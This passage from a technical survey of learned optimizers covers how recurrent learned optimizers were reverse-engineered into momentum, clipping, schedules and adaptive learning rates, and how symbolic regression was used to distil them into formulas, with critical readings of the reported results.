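Unlike LPO, a recurrent optimizer has an internal state that depends on earlier gradients. Even if its only input is the current gradient of one parameter, the same gradient can therefore lead to a large step early in training and a small one later. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, worked out what several such optimizers do by studying how their states change. They found momentum, clipping and other standard techniques that nobody had built into the networks, as well as a few behaviours with no obvious hand-designed counterpart.

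### Optimizers with the gradient as their only input

At step $k$, the optimizer first updates its state $h$, which is a list of numbers, and then changes the parameter $x$:

$$h^{k+1} = F(h^k, g^k), \qquad x^{k+1} = x^k + w^\top h^{k+1}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $x$, the function $F$ determines how the state changes, and the readout weights $w$ convert the state into a step. Each parameter of the learner has its own state, but all share $F$ and $w$.

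Many hand-designed optimizers fit this template. Momentum keeps one number per parameter, the velocity $v$. At each step, it replaces $v$ with $\beta v + g$ and moves the parameter by $-\alpha v$. RMSProp keeps a running average of squared gradients and divides each gradient by the square root of that average, which shortens the steps of parameters with large gradients. Adam combines the two. In the learned optimizers, $F$ is a gated recurrent unit, a standard type of small network with memory, and meta-learning sets its weights together with $w$.

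The researchers meta-trained optimizers on each of four tasks and analysed the best one for each:

- Linear regression with randomly generated data, where the loss is a simple bowl (a quadratic function).
- The Rosenbrock function $(1-x)^2 + 100(y-x^2)^2$, a standard test with two parameters and a narrow curved valley.
- Two moons, in which a network with 8,577 parameters learns to separate two interlocking crescents of points.
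- MNIST, in which a network with 82,250 parameters learns to recognise handwritten digits from batches of 100 images. Only here are the gradients noisy.

The outer loop minimized the average loss over a 200-step run. The researchers computed meta-gradients through the entire run, which limited them to small tasks. Each optimizer took a few hours to meta-train on one chip.

For comparison, the researchers tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam separately for every task, trying 2,500 random combinations of settings for each and choosing the best by the same average loss. The learned optimizer had a lower average loss than all three on every task, over 64 test problems. This measure favours fast early progress. On linear regression, momentum was still reducing the loss late in training, but the learned optimizer did better overall because its loss was lower early on.

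### The update function

To see what an optimizer does in a given state, one can hold $h$ fixed and plot the step against the gradient:

$$\Delta x(g) = w^\top F(h, g)$$

Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this the update function. The plot is a single curve however many numbers the state contains, and familiar techniques give it recognisable shapes. Gradient descent gives a straight line through the origin, with slope $-\alpha$. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. Momentum shifts the whole line up or down. For example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.9$ and a velocity of 2, the parameter moves by −0.18 even if the current gradient is zero. With RMSProp, the line still passes through the origin, but its slope varies with the average of squared gradients.

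The effective learning rate is the size of the update function's slope at $g = 0$, which measures how strongly the step responds to a small change in the gradient. This one number is a reasonable summary because the learned update functions were straight in the middle and bent only at the extremes.

But each plot covers only one state, and a recurrent network has infinitely many. The second tool identifies which states matter and how the optimizer moves between them.

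### From fixed points to momentum

A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that stays the same as long as the gradient stays at some value $g^*$, so that $h^* = F(h^*, g^*)$. There is usually no way to solve this equation directly for a neural network. The researchers instead used a numerical search for states that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|F(h, g^*) - h\right\|^2$$

which measures how far the state moves in one step. The search can find different points depending on where it begins. In an earlier study of networks that classify the sentiment of reviews, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, started it many times from states that the network had visited in use, so that it would find fixed points relevant to the network's operation.

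Close to a fixed point, a straight-line approximation of $F$ is accurate. Let $d = h - h^*$ be the distance from a fixed point with $g^* = 0$. Then

$$d^{k+1} \approx J\,d^k + b\,g^k$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of the derivatives of each number in the new state with respect to each number in the old one, and $b$ contains the derivatives with respect to the gradient. These equations are entangled, because every number in the state can affect every other. Eigenvectors separate them. A left eigenvector $u_j$ of $J$ satisfies $u_j^\top J = \beta_j u_j^\top$, where the number $\beta_j$ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying the equation above by $u_j^\top$ and writing $v_j = u_j^\top d$ gives

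$$v_j^{k+1} \approx \beta_j v_j^k + \alpha_j g^k, \qquad \alpha_j = u_j^\top b$$

This is the velocity equation of momentum, with the eigenvalue in the role of $\beta$. A state of $N$ numbers therefore behaves like $N$ separate velocities, called modes, and the readout adds them together with fixed weights. The appendix of the paper measures the state from zero and not from $h^*$, which adds a constant to each equation. (One intermediate line there also has a sign error, but it affects only that constant.)

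A made-up optimizer with a state of two numbers illustrates the procedure:

$$h_1' = 0.7h_1 + 0.2h_2 + g, \qquad h_2' = 0.2h_1 + 0.7h_2, \qquad \Delta x = -0.06h_1' - 0.04h_2'$$

It is hard to tell from these equations what the optimizer does. The eigenvalues of its Jacobian are 0.9 and 0.5, and the corresponding modes are $v_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $v_2 = h_1 - h_2$. In terms of the modes, the same optimizer is

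$$v_1' = 0.9v_1 + g, \qquad v_2' = 0.5v_2 + g, \qquad \Delta x = -0.05v_1' - 0.01v_2'$$

Suppose the gradient is 1 at the first step and zero afterwards.

| Step | Slow mode $v_1$ | Fast mode $v_2$ | Change in the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.060 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.050 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.043 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.125 | −0.038 |
| 11 | 0.349 | 0.001 | −0.017 |

The parameter moves by −0.52 in total, and the slow mode accounts for −0.50 of that. So ordinary momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.05 describes this optimizer well, although its first step is off by a sixth. An eigenvalue closer to 1 means a longer memory, and a mode with an eigenvalue of exactly 1 never fades.

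The example also shows the limits of a linear formula. As a function of the gradient $g$, the step is $-0.06g - 0.045v_1 - 0.005v_2$. The state can shift this line up or down, but it cannot bend the line or change its slope of −0.06. Clipping requires a bend, and schedules and adaptive learning rates require changes in slope. The linear formula at a single fixed point cannot show any of these, so the researchers had to look for them by comparing update functions at different states.

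### Momentum

On linear regression, Rosenbrock and two moons, the states of all parameters converged to a single fixed point during training. The states around this point lay roughly along a line, and moving along that line shifted the update function vertically, as momentum does. One or two modes were responsible for most of this behaviour.

The MNIST optimizer was less simple. Its states ended up at different places along a line of fixed points, and several modes had large learning rates. The second, third and fourth modes shifted the update function vertically, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues interpret as momentum with several timescales. Other researchers had already proposed a hand-designed optimizer of this kind, called aggregated momentum.

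The best evidence comes from an extra optimizer for linear regression that performed only as well as tuned momentum. One of its modes stood apart from the rest, with an eigenvalue and learning rate that matched the best settings for momentum, which can also be derived mathematically for this task. When run without the rest of the network, that mode behaved almost exactly like the full optimizer, so in this case a closed form did replace a neural network. But the formula was already well known, and with more meta-training the network began to outperform momentum, so the formula describes an earlier stage of training and not the better optimizers.

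### Clipping and changing learning rates

The update functions flatten for large gradients, which amounts to a soft form of clipping. The linear regression optimizer mostly stayed on the straight part of its curve, whereas the Rosenbrock optimizer used the flat parts much more. This fits the Rosenbrock function, whose gradient varies greatly in size. At (0.5, 0.25), on the valley floor, the derivative with respect to $x$ is −1. At (−2, −1), a corner of the region from which training starts, it is −4,006. With a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent would move $x$ by 0.001 at the first point and by 4, the full width of the region, at the second. Clipping permits a higher learning rate in the valley without such large steps elsewhere.

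For MNIST, the curve instead bends back, so beyond a certain size a larger gradient produces a smaller step. This bend recurred in several optimizers meta-trained from different random seeds, and the researchers say they don't know what benefit it has, if any. As with the spikes in LPO's map, recurrence alone doesn't show that the bend is useful.

Some of the optimizers also follow a learning-rate schedule, even though they receive no step count as input. Their initial state is not a fixed point, so it drifts towards one even if every gradient is zero. On linear regression and MNIST, the researchers ran the optimizer with zero gradients and measured the slope of the update function along the way. The effective learning rate rose and then fell, like the warm-up and decay that practitioners often program by hand. The drift is perpendicular to the readout weights, so it changes the learning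 rate without moving the parameter. The researchers saw no clear schedule on the other two tasks.

Learning rates also respond to the gradients themselves. The researchers repeated the search for fixed points with $g^*$ held at a range of nonzero values. On the first three tasks, the fixed points form an S-shaped curve, with those for large positive gradients at one end, those for large negative gradients at the other and the usual fixed point in the middle. Each fixed point attracts nearby states, so a series of large gradients pulls the state towards one end of the curve. The slope of the update function is shallower there, which makes the steps smaller.

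The effect resembles RMSProp's, but the mechanism differs. RMSProp squares each gradient, which removes its sign. On the S-shaped curve, gradients of opposite sign move the state in opposite directions, so a parameter whose large gradients keep alternating in sign might stay near the middle and keep a high learning rate, whereas RMSProp would reduce the rate. Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't report testing that case. They observe that the lowest learning rates along the curve roughly match the best fixed learning rate for momentum. Their explanation is that a fixed rate has to be safe for the largest gradients that might occur, but the learned optimizer can take bigger steps when gradients are small.

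On MNIST, the line of fixed points seems to serve a similar purpose. One eigenvalue there has a magnitude close to 1, so a state pushed along the line stays at its new position. The slope of the update function also varies greatly along the line. A parameter can therefore keep its own learning rate even after its gradients have shrunk.

### Different rates for different layers

The MNIST optimizer also treats parts of the network differently. Its states, averaged over all parameters of the same type in the same layer, followed different paths for different groups. Biases had much lower effective learning rates than weights, and among parameters of one type, later layers had higher rates than earlier ones. The optimizer's only input is the gradient, so it has no direct information about layers. The differences in treatment probably come from differences in gradient size. In the later layers,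 the biases had much larger gradients than the weights at the start of training.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this finding is "correlative, not causal", because the optimizer may be separating parameters by some other property that varies with layer and type. The separation also may not be a distinct mechanism, since an optimizer that lowers the learning rate wherever gradients are large would give those biases smaller steps anyway, and the researchers suspect that the line of fixed points produces the separation. One could check by rescaling the bias gradients to the size of the weight gradients and seeing whether the difference in learning rates disappears.

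The mechanisms varied between tasks as follows.

| Mechanism | Linear regression | Rosenbrock | Two moons | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | One or two modes | One or two modes | One or two modes | Several modes |
| Soft clipping | Little used | Much used | Present | Curve bends back |
| Schedule without input | Warm-up and decay | None clear | None clear | Warm-up and decay |
| Learning-rate adaptation | S-shaped curve | S-shaped curve | S-shaped curve | Line of fixed points at zero gradient |
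| Rates by layer and type | No | No | No | Yes (correlational) |

### Why the list does not add up to a formula

The analysis gives an accurate linear formula near each fixed point and, elsewhere, curves that show how the update function changes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concede that they "still lack a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together. They suggest that symbolic regression might extract a compact optimizer, and other researchers later fitted formulas to learned optimizers automatically.

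Writing the formula by hand would be difficult even with the list of mechanisms. One could begin with momentum, pass the gradient through a flattening function such as $\tanh$, and multiply by a learning rate that depends on time and on recent gradients. But the mechanisms share one state. A large gradient adds to the velocity and also pulls the state along the S-shaped curve, and during the first steps the schedule's drift affects the state too. The list doesn't include how these effects combine, and different combinations would be different optimizers. It also doesn't include how much each mechanism contributes to the lower loss. To measure that, the researchers would have had to build simplified optimizers and train learners with them, as they did for the one that imitated momentum.

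The linear formulas also leave out the problem the optimizer is solving. During training, each step changes the parameter, which changes the next gradient, which changes the optimizer's state. Fixed-point analysis removes this feedback by setting the gradient by hand. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) keeps the feedback and calculates eigenvalues for the learner's parameters on quadratic losses. Convergence depends on the loss as well as the optimizer. For example, gradient descent on the loss $\frac{1}{2}Hx^2$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - \alpha H$ at each step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor is 0.5 if the curvature $H$ is 5, and $x$ shrinks towards the minimum. If $H$ is 30, the factor is −2 and the magnitude of $x$ grows without limit. The optimizer is the same in both cases, so analysing it alone could not distinguish them. A recovered momentum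 formula therefore comes with a convergence guarantee only for losses whose curvature stays within known limits.

Harrison and colleagues used their analysis to design a more stable learned optimizer, partly by adding a conventional descent term to the network's output. After meta-training on a single small network, the optimizer could train a transformer with 175 times as many parameters. Although they didn't derive a formula from it, their work shows that analysing a learned rule can be useful.

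### Do the mechanisms recur in other optimizers?

Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, studied similar recurrent optimizers, which again received only gradients as input and trained small networks on MNIST. They examined the optimizers' updates rather than their hidden states. The updates were largest at the start and gradually came to resemble Adam's in size, which is consistent with a decaying schedule. Extreme fluctuations were rarer in the updates than in the gradients, as expected from soft clipping. The optimizers had been trained on runs of 200 steps, and on two of the three types of network the loss began to rise after about 500 steps.

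Sobotka and colleagues also reported that the learned optimizers moved a network's parameters a great deal, especially early in training, in directions that leave its output unchanged. For example, adding the same number to all the biases of a softmax layer, which converts scores into probabilities, has no effect on the output. The gradient never points in such directions. Optimizers penalised for these movements during meta-training were much slower, which suggests that the freedom to make them is important.

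However, the penalty may have suppressed a side effect of known techniques rather than a new strategy. The gradients of a softmax layer's biases always add up to zero. Suppose they are 0.1, 0.5 and −0.6. Clipping them at 0.5 gives 0.1, 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0.1, so the clipped step has a component in the penalised direction. Per-parameter learning rates have the same effect. The penalty therefore also discourages clipping and adaptation, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

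*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger learned optimizer, meta-trained on a wide range of tasks. VeLO's steps grow rapidly at first, shrink, grow slowly through the first half of training or longer, and shrink again near the end. The warm-up and final decay are standard practice, but the slow growth between them was new to the researchers. Within one network, step sizes can differ between groups of parameters by up to six orders of magnitude, far more than with the hand-designed optimizers they examined. VeLO also takes smaller steps for larger models, as practitioners do when they tune learning rates by hand.

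Schedules and separate learning rates do recur at scale, at least as behaviours, but VeLO may not produce them in the same way. It receives the fraction of training completed as an input, so it doesn't need a drifting internal state to track progress. It also receives the training loss, and when the researchers substituted the loss on held-out data, it took smaller steps and overfitted less. Metz and colleagues list reverse-engineering VeLO's techniques, in the manner of the 2020 study, among their open questions. There seems to be no published fixed-point analysis of an optimizer at this scale. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) reports that the steps of OPEN, a smaller optimizer for reinforcement learning, align best with momentum at roughly the timescales that suit Adam, but it warns against strong claims about OPEN's behaviour.

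It is harder to tell whether recent optimizers have learned momentum, because designers now supply it. The learned optimizers in *GradMetaNet* (2025) receive the step number and six running averages of the gradient, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.1 to 0.9999. The eigenvalue of such an average is $\beta$ by construction, so finding it again would reveal nothing about what meta-learning discovered. Designers have also built in other items on the list. *Narrowing the Focus* (2024) describes an optimizer that meta-learns 16 numbers for each layer of the network, so that it can treat layers differently without telling them apart by their gradients.

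A built-in structure can also rule mechanisms out. Lan, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning*, designed an optimizer whose step has the form

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}$$

as in Adam, with two recurrent networks supplying $m$ and $v$ and a small constant $\epsilon$ preventing division by zero. But $m$ always has the sign of the current gradient. The step can therefore never go against the current gradient's direction of descent, which ordinary momentum does whenever the velocity outweighs a new gradient of opposite sign. The networks' memory can change only the length of the step. In this case a reader can establish what the optimizer doesn't do from the formula around the networks, without analysing their weights.

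*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) fixes the most surrounding structure in advance. Its optimizer receives three running averages of the gradient and one of its square, and the user chooses the learning rate and schedule. Meta-learning sets only a small network with eight units per layer, which converts these averages and some other inputs into a step that the algorithm then rescales to a standard size. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on tiny image tasks, and the resulting optimizer could train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. In a simpler version, limiting the overall size of each step instead of rescaling it raised a small language model's validation loss from 3.81 to 4.08. This is compatible with the earlier finding about clipping, because the recurrent optimizers flatten the response to each parameter's gradient separately, not the size of the whole step.

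Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo2 with Muon, which helps to show how much the learned network adds to momentum. Muon is a hand-designed optimizer that applies a further matrix operation to the momentum of each layer's weights. The version of Celo2 they tested differs only in applying this operation to the learned network's output instead of to momentum. On a language model with 124 million parameters, the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon, although Celo2 was ahead for most of the run. The network may have learned something close to momentum, or a different rule that works about as well. Its memory consists of running averages with known formulas, so a search for fixed points couldn't settle the question. The unknown part is an ordinary function of named inputs, and one could investigate it by fitting a formula to its outputs.

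## Fitting formulas to learned optimizers by automatic search

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, used symbolic regression to turn recurrent optimizers into formulas, so nobody had to decide beforehand which mechanisms a formula should contain or how they interact. They wanted the optimizers to be readable and to use less memory. A recurrent optimizer stores a hidden state for every parameter it trains, which makes it hard to use on large networks. The formulas kept most of the performance of some optimizers and lost much of the performance of others, depending largely on which inputs the original received.

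### From a hidden state to a 20-step window

Zheng and colleagues first meta-train a neural optimizer in the ordinary way, then record its inputs and outputs while it trains learners. A genetic search fits formulas to 5,000 of these records, evolving a population of 200 formulas over 300 iterations. The researchers can then keep the chosen formula's structure and meta-train its constants on a new task. The search took five hours on a CPU, and retuning the constants took up to 20 hours on a GPU.

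Searching directly for a good update rule would require training learners with every candidate formula. Comparing a candidate with a table of the learned optimizer's recorded outputs takes much less computation, but the search then selects formulas by how closely they match the optimizer, without measuring how well they train a learner.

A fitted formula has no hidden state, so Zheng and colleagues give it the 20 most recent values of each input, $g_t, g_{t-1}, \ldots, g_{t-19}$. Older values have no effect. With momentum, a gradient from $i$ steps ago has weight $\beta^i$, so a 20-step window covers $1-\beta^{20}$ of the total weight. This is 88% for $\beta = 0.9$, but only 18% for 0.99 and 2% for 0.999, the usual setting for Adam's average of squared gradients. A window also can't hold the kind of lasting memory that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in their MNIST optimizer.

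The search can use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, squares, square roots, exponentials and powers, which are enough for most conventional optimizers. It can also use functions that appear in neural networks or limit large values: tanh, sinh and its inverse asinh, ReLU, and erfc (the complementary error function). To keep every expression valid, the researchers extend roots and powers to negative numbers by preserving the sign, so $\sqrt{-4}$ counts as −2. They also rescale every input to a variance of 1 so that variables of very different sizes are comparable. Anyone who reuses a formula has to reproduce that scaling, because its constants apply to the rescaled inputs.

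### Can the search recover an optimizer that people already know?

Before distilling neural networks, Zheng and colleagues fitted formulas to the outputs of known update rules. They used gradients from training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters. They measured fidelity with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a formula that always predicts the average output.

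| Known rule | Recovered formula | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, $-0.01g_t$ | $-0.01g_t$ | 1.0 |
| Sum of past gradients with weights 1, 0.9, 0.8, … 0.1 | Sum with weights 1, 1, 0.81, 0.72, 0.56, 0.44, 0.44, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.94 |
| A made-up function, $e^{g_{t-4}} + 2g_{t-2} + g_{t-1} + g_t^2$ | With rounded constants, $1 + g_{t-4} + 2\tanh(g_{t-2} + 0.47g_{t-1} - 0.1g_{t-9}) + g_t^2$ | 0.98 |
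| Momentum, $\beta = 0.6$ | Sum of the five latest gradients with weights 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12, plus $0.05\,\mathrm{asinh}(g_{t-5} + g_{t-6})$ | 0.97 |
| Adam, 0.9 | A weighted sum of gradients and their asinh, divided by the root of a weighted sum of squares | 0.89 |

The momentum formula is easy to recognise because its first five weights are close to the correct values of 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and 0.130. The search combined two older gradients inside an unnecessary asinh and dropped the rest. The formula doesn't contain $\beta$, so a reader has to notice that each weight is about 0.6 times the one before it, and that the pattern presumably continues.

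The made-up function in the third row shows more clearly how a recovered formula can mislead. For small $x$, $e^x$ is close to $1 + x$ and $2\tanh(x)$ is close to $2x$, so the recovered formula is roughly right for small gradients, but it is wrong for large ones. When $g_{t-4} = 2$, the original term is 7.4 and the recovered one is 3.0. The tanh term cannot exceed 2, whereas the terms it replaces grow without limit. The formula has an $R^2$ of 0.98, but a reader who took it literally would report a clipping mechanism that does not exist.

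Zheng and colleagues conclude that the search "faithfully reproduces the known equations", but the results in their appendix are weaker. When they repeat the exercise on the small problems used for the learned optimizers, $R^2$ is 0.83 and 0.85 for momentum with $\beta = 0.5$, and only 0.25 and 0.31 for Adam. The paper doesn't explain why these Adam values are so far below the 0.89 in the main text, although the gradients came from different learners. If a network had learned exactly Adam from raw gradients, this search might well have failed to find the formula.

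### Reading a formula distilled from an LSTM

As a demonstration, the researchers distilled an optimizer built from an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network. It had learned to train small image classifiers on MNIST digits. One of the resulting formulas is

$$\Delta x_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\mathrm{asinh}(t)}\left(\mathrm{erfc}\left(\sinh(g_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i\tanh(g_{t-i})\right) - 1\right)$$

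The factor in front is a learning-rate schedule. For large $t$, $\mathrm{asinh}(t)$ is close to $\log(2t)$, so the factor approximately follows the power law $0.013\,(2t)^{-0.835}$. The factor starts at 0.013 and falls to 0.0011 at step 10 and 0.00016 at step 100.

$\mathrm{erfc}(z) - 1$ falls along an S-shaped curve from 1 for very negative $z$ to −1 for very positive $z$. The step therefore has the opposite sign to $z$, and its size can never exceed the schedule, much like soft clipping. Taken at face value, the schedule prevents any parameter from moving by more than about 0.11 in the first 1,000 steps, a kind of fact that is nearly impossible to read off an LSTM's weights.

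Inside the curve, the sum over past gradients acts as momentum. Each past gradient goes through a tanh, so it can contribute at most $c_i$, however large it was. The current gradient goes through a sinh, which exaggerates large values. For example, a current gradient of 3 contributes about 10, which will usually outweigh the past gradients.

The formula also contains a mechanism that Zheng and colleagues don't mention. Let $m$ be the sum over past gradients. The slope of the step with respect to the current gradient, at $g_t = 0$, is proportional to $e^{-m^2}$, so the effective learning rate at $m = 1$ is 37% of its value at $m = 0$. A run of large gradients with the same sign therefore makes the optimizer less sensitive to the next one, whereas gradients of alternating sign largely cancel in $m$ (if the weights $c_i$ share a sign) and leave the sensitivity high. Maheswaranathan and colleagues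 found a similar dependence in other recurrent optimizers by locating fixed points, but here we can find it by taking one derivative of the formula.

The evidence for this reading is limited. The paper omits the 20 values of $c_i$, so nobody can check their signs or run the formula. It also gives no $R^2$ for the formula, and formulas for the same type of LSTM reached only 0.46 and 0.54 on two other problems. The formula contains the step number $t$, although the paper lists only gradients as inputs, so the researchers evidently gave the search $t$ as an additional variable. The LSTM presumably tracked progress through its hidden state, so the formula describes the result of that tracking but not how it works.

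### Measuring how far back a rule looks, and how complicated it is

Zheng and colleagues propose two numbers for comparing optimizers once a formula is available. The temporal perception field is the average age of the gradients that a rule uses, weighted by the size of their coefficients:

$$\mathrm{TPF} = \sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\frac{|c_i|}{\sum_j |c_j|}\,i$$

Gradient descent uses only the current gradient, so its value is 0. For momentum, the weights are proportional to $\beta^i$. Over an unlimited past they add up to $1/(1-\beta)$, and the sum of $i\beta^i$ is $\beta/(1-\beta)^2$. Dividing gives

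$$\mathrm{TPF} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

which is 1.5 for $\beta = 0.6$ and 9 for $\beta = 0.9$. Formulas fitted to a window give lower values. The recovered momentum formula in the table above comes to about 1.25 and not 1.5, because it lacks the oldest gradients. For $\beta = 0.9$, cutting the past off after 20 steps reduces the value from 9 to 6.2.

The paper reports a temporal perception field of 25.2 for the LSTM that reads raw gradients, and 27.4 for a version with improved training. Neither value is possible with a 20-step window, because the oldest gradient has an age of 19 and the weighted average cannot exceed that. Equal weights would give 9.5. An average of 25.2 requires a window of at least 27 steps. The researchers may have used a longer window here (they say 20 is the setting unless otherwise specified) or calculated the measure differently, but they don't say which. The values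 for the other optimizers, between 2.0 and 5.7, are possible with a 20-step window.

Mapping complexity is the complexity score of the simplest formula that matches the teacher to within a chosen error. The score depends on the number and types of operators and on the number of inputs. The six learned optimizers in the paper score between 67 and 221. Zheng and colleagues approximate momentum's score as $\frac{1}{2}i_0^2$, where $i_0$ is the age at which a gradient's weight has dropped to 0.05. With $\beta = 0.9$, $i_0$ is 28.4 and the score is about 404, six times that of the simplest learned optimizer. But momentum is a one-line rule if the formula can keep a running average. Adam scores 1 in the same comparison because its normalised running average counts as an input. Mapping complexity therefore depends on which inputs the formula can use, and comparing optimizers with different inputs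 can be badly misleading.

The paper suggests that optimizers with a longer perception field converge faster, and that those with lower complexity transfer better. The evidence for the claim about speed comes from two pairs of LSTMs with the same inputs. In each pair, the LSTM with improved training had a longer perception field and a lower loss, but the improved training could easily have caused both.

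### How much performance the formulas kept

The main test of survival uses six LSTM optimizers, meta-trained on a small MNIST classifier and then tested on a deeper one. This is a mild form of out-of-distribution testing, since the data are the same. Two of the LSTMs read raw gradients. The others read inputs that already contain most of Adam, namely

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}, \qquad \hat g_t = \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

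where $m$ and $v$ are running averages of the gradient and its square. The last LSTM has a third input of the same kind, with trainable exponents.

| Teacher's inputs | Mapping complexity | Loss with teacher | Loss with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients | 182.9 | 0.23 ± 0.13 | 0.33 ± 0.26 |
| Raw gradients, improved training | 220.6 | 0.19 ± 0.16 | 0.33 ± 0.19 |
| Two Adam-style inputs | 104.7 | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 0.14 ± 0.09 |
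| Two Adam-style inputs, improved training | 121.4 | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| Two Adam-style inputs, smaller network | 80.3 | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
| Three Adam-style inputs, smaller network | 67.0 | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.04 |

Every formula did worse than its teacher. For the raw-gradient LSTM with improved training, the loss rose 74%, from 0.19 to 0.33. Both raw-gradient formulas ended at the same loss, so the benefit of the improved training was lost. For the best teacher, the loss rose only from 0.08 to 0.09. The spreads are wide, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the contrast between the two kinds of input is clear.

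Fidelity shows the same contrast. On the small problems, $R^2$ was 0.93 or 0.94 for the LSTMs with Adam-style inputs that the researchers checked, against about 0.5 for those with raw gradients. Much of this difference is probably because people had already built the running averages and the division by $\sqrt{v}$ into the Adam-style inputs. The search didn't have to rediscover these operations, which the test on Adam suggests it does badly.

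The raw-gradient formulas also changed completely with the meta-training problem. After meta-training on an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the LSTM yielded

$$\Delta x_t = -\frac{1}{s}\Big(0.02g_t + 0.008g_{t-1} + 0.004g_{t-2} - 0.0002\left[\tanh(g_{t-3}) + \tanh(g_{t-4})\right]\Big)$$

where $s$ is the square root of the sum of the last three squared gradients. This resembles Adam with a very short memory. After meta-training on an MNIST classifier, the formula instead took larger steps when the last two gradients agreed in sign and smaller steps when they disagreed. A third formula, from an artificial test function, mainly compresses the gradient, so that making small gradients 100 times larger makes the step only about 8 times larger.

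The LSTM may have learned three different rules, but the differences between the formulas may also come from the search, since an $R^2$ near 0.5 leaves about half of the LSTM's behaviour unexplained. An experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests the search is responsible. To test whether the sinh and asinh in the MNIST formula were necessary, they ran a search without them. It returned a formula with a square root over eight past gradients and an $R^2$ of 0.53, compared with 0.54 for the original. Because the two formulas fit almost equally well, the hyperbolic functions are weak evidence about what the LSTM learned.

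With three Adam-style inputs, the search returned the same structure for all three meta-training problems:

$$\Delta x_t = -\sum_{u\in\{\hat m,\hat g,\hat n\}}\ \sum_{\tau} W_{u,\tau}\,\gamma\tanh\left(\frac{u_{t-\tau}}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\hat n$ is the additional input and $W$ holds one weight for each input at each step of the window. Since $\gamma\tanh(u/\gamma)$ levels off at $\gamma$, the rule is a weighted sum of softly clipped inputs. The structure is readable, but with a 20-step window it has 60 weights, which the paper doesn't list. A direct implementation also has to store 60 past values for every parameter of the learner, whereas Adam stores two values.

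### The ResNet-50 result

Zheng and colleagues tested this last formula on a much larger task, training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. It reached a test accuracy of 95.40%, compared with 95.31% for the best of the 12 settings they tried for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The difference is 9 of the 10,000 test images, and they report no spread between runs.

This result is limited evidence about distillation, because the formula had changed a good deal since the search. It matched its teacher with an $R^2$ of 0.88, and the researchers then retuned its constants on ResNet-50 itself. The 95.40% score therefore comes from a formula trained on the same task. The researchers did not compare it with the teacher, which needed too much memory to run at this scale.

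The appendix reports what happened without retuning.

| Teacher and its meta-training problem | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Three Adam-style inputs, test function | 91.3 | 95.4 |
| Three Adam-style inputs, MNIST | 93.8 | 95.3 |
| Three Adam-style inputs, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 95.5 |
| Raw gradients, test function | 13.4 | 10.0 |
| Raw gradients, MNIST | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| Raw gradients, CIFAR-10 | 83.2 | 84.5 |

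The formula behind the headline result comes from the test function. Before retuning, it reached 91.3% accuracy, below all 12 settings of SGD, and retuning added the 4 points that made it competitive. Still, 91.3% is impressive given that the learned optimizer it was fitted to had trained for three minutes on a problem with ten variables. Retuning improved two of the raw-gradient formulas by only about a point and left the third at 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, which suggests that the problem was their structure and not just their constants.

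Performance also depended heavily on formula length. Formulas with complexity scores of 10, 100 and 200 reached 93.5%, 95.4% and 12.0%, respectively. The longest formula presumably failed because it had fitted quirks of the recorded data. The researchers chose 100 partly because it performed best, so they used the final task to select the formula's structure as well as to tune its constants.

The comparisons on other tasks are mixed. The formula beat the best listed SGD setting on MobileNetV2, another image classifier, by 75.22% to 74.90%, but lost on ResNet-152 by 78.07% to 80.26%. It also beat AdamW, a variant of Adam, on all six language tasks with the text model BERT, without further retuning. But AdamW ran with a learning rate of 0.0005, about ten times the highest rate people normally use to fine-tune BERT. The ResNet-50 baselines are also questionable. A plot of that experiment shows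 78.34% for what appear to be the same SGD settings that score 95.31% in the table, and Adam stays at 10%. Overall, these results support little more than a tie with well-tuned SGD.

### What later systems fit their formulas to

Several later systems combine learning with formulas but are not further examples of this approach. The most similar work appeared in the same year and used no automatic search. In *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022) meta-learned an evolution strategy, the kind of gradient-free method that Lu and colleagues used to train LPO. At each step, the strategy moves towards an average of its candidate solutions, weighted by how well they score. One small network sets the weights and another sets the learning rates.

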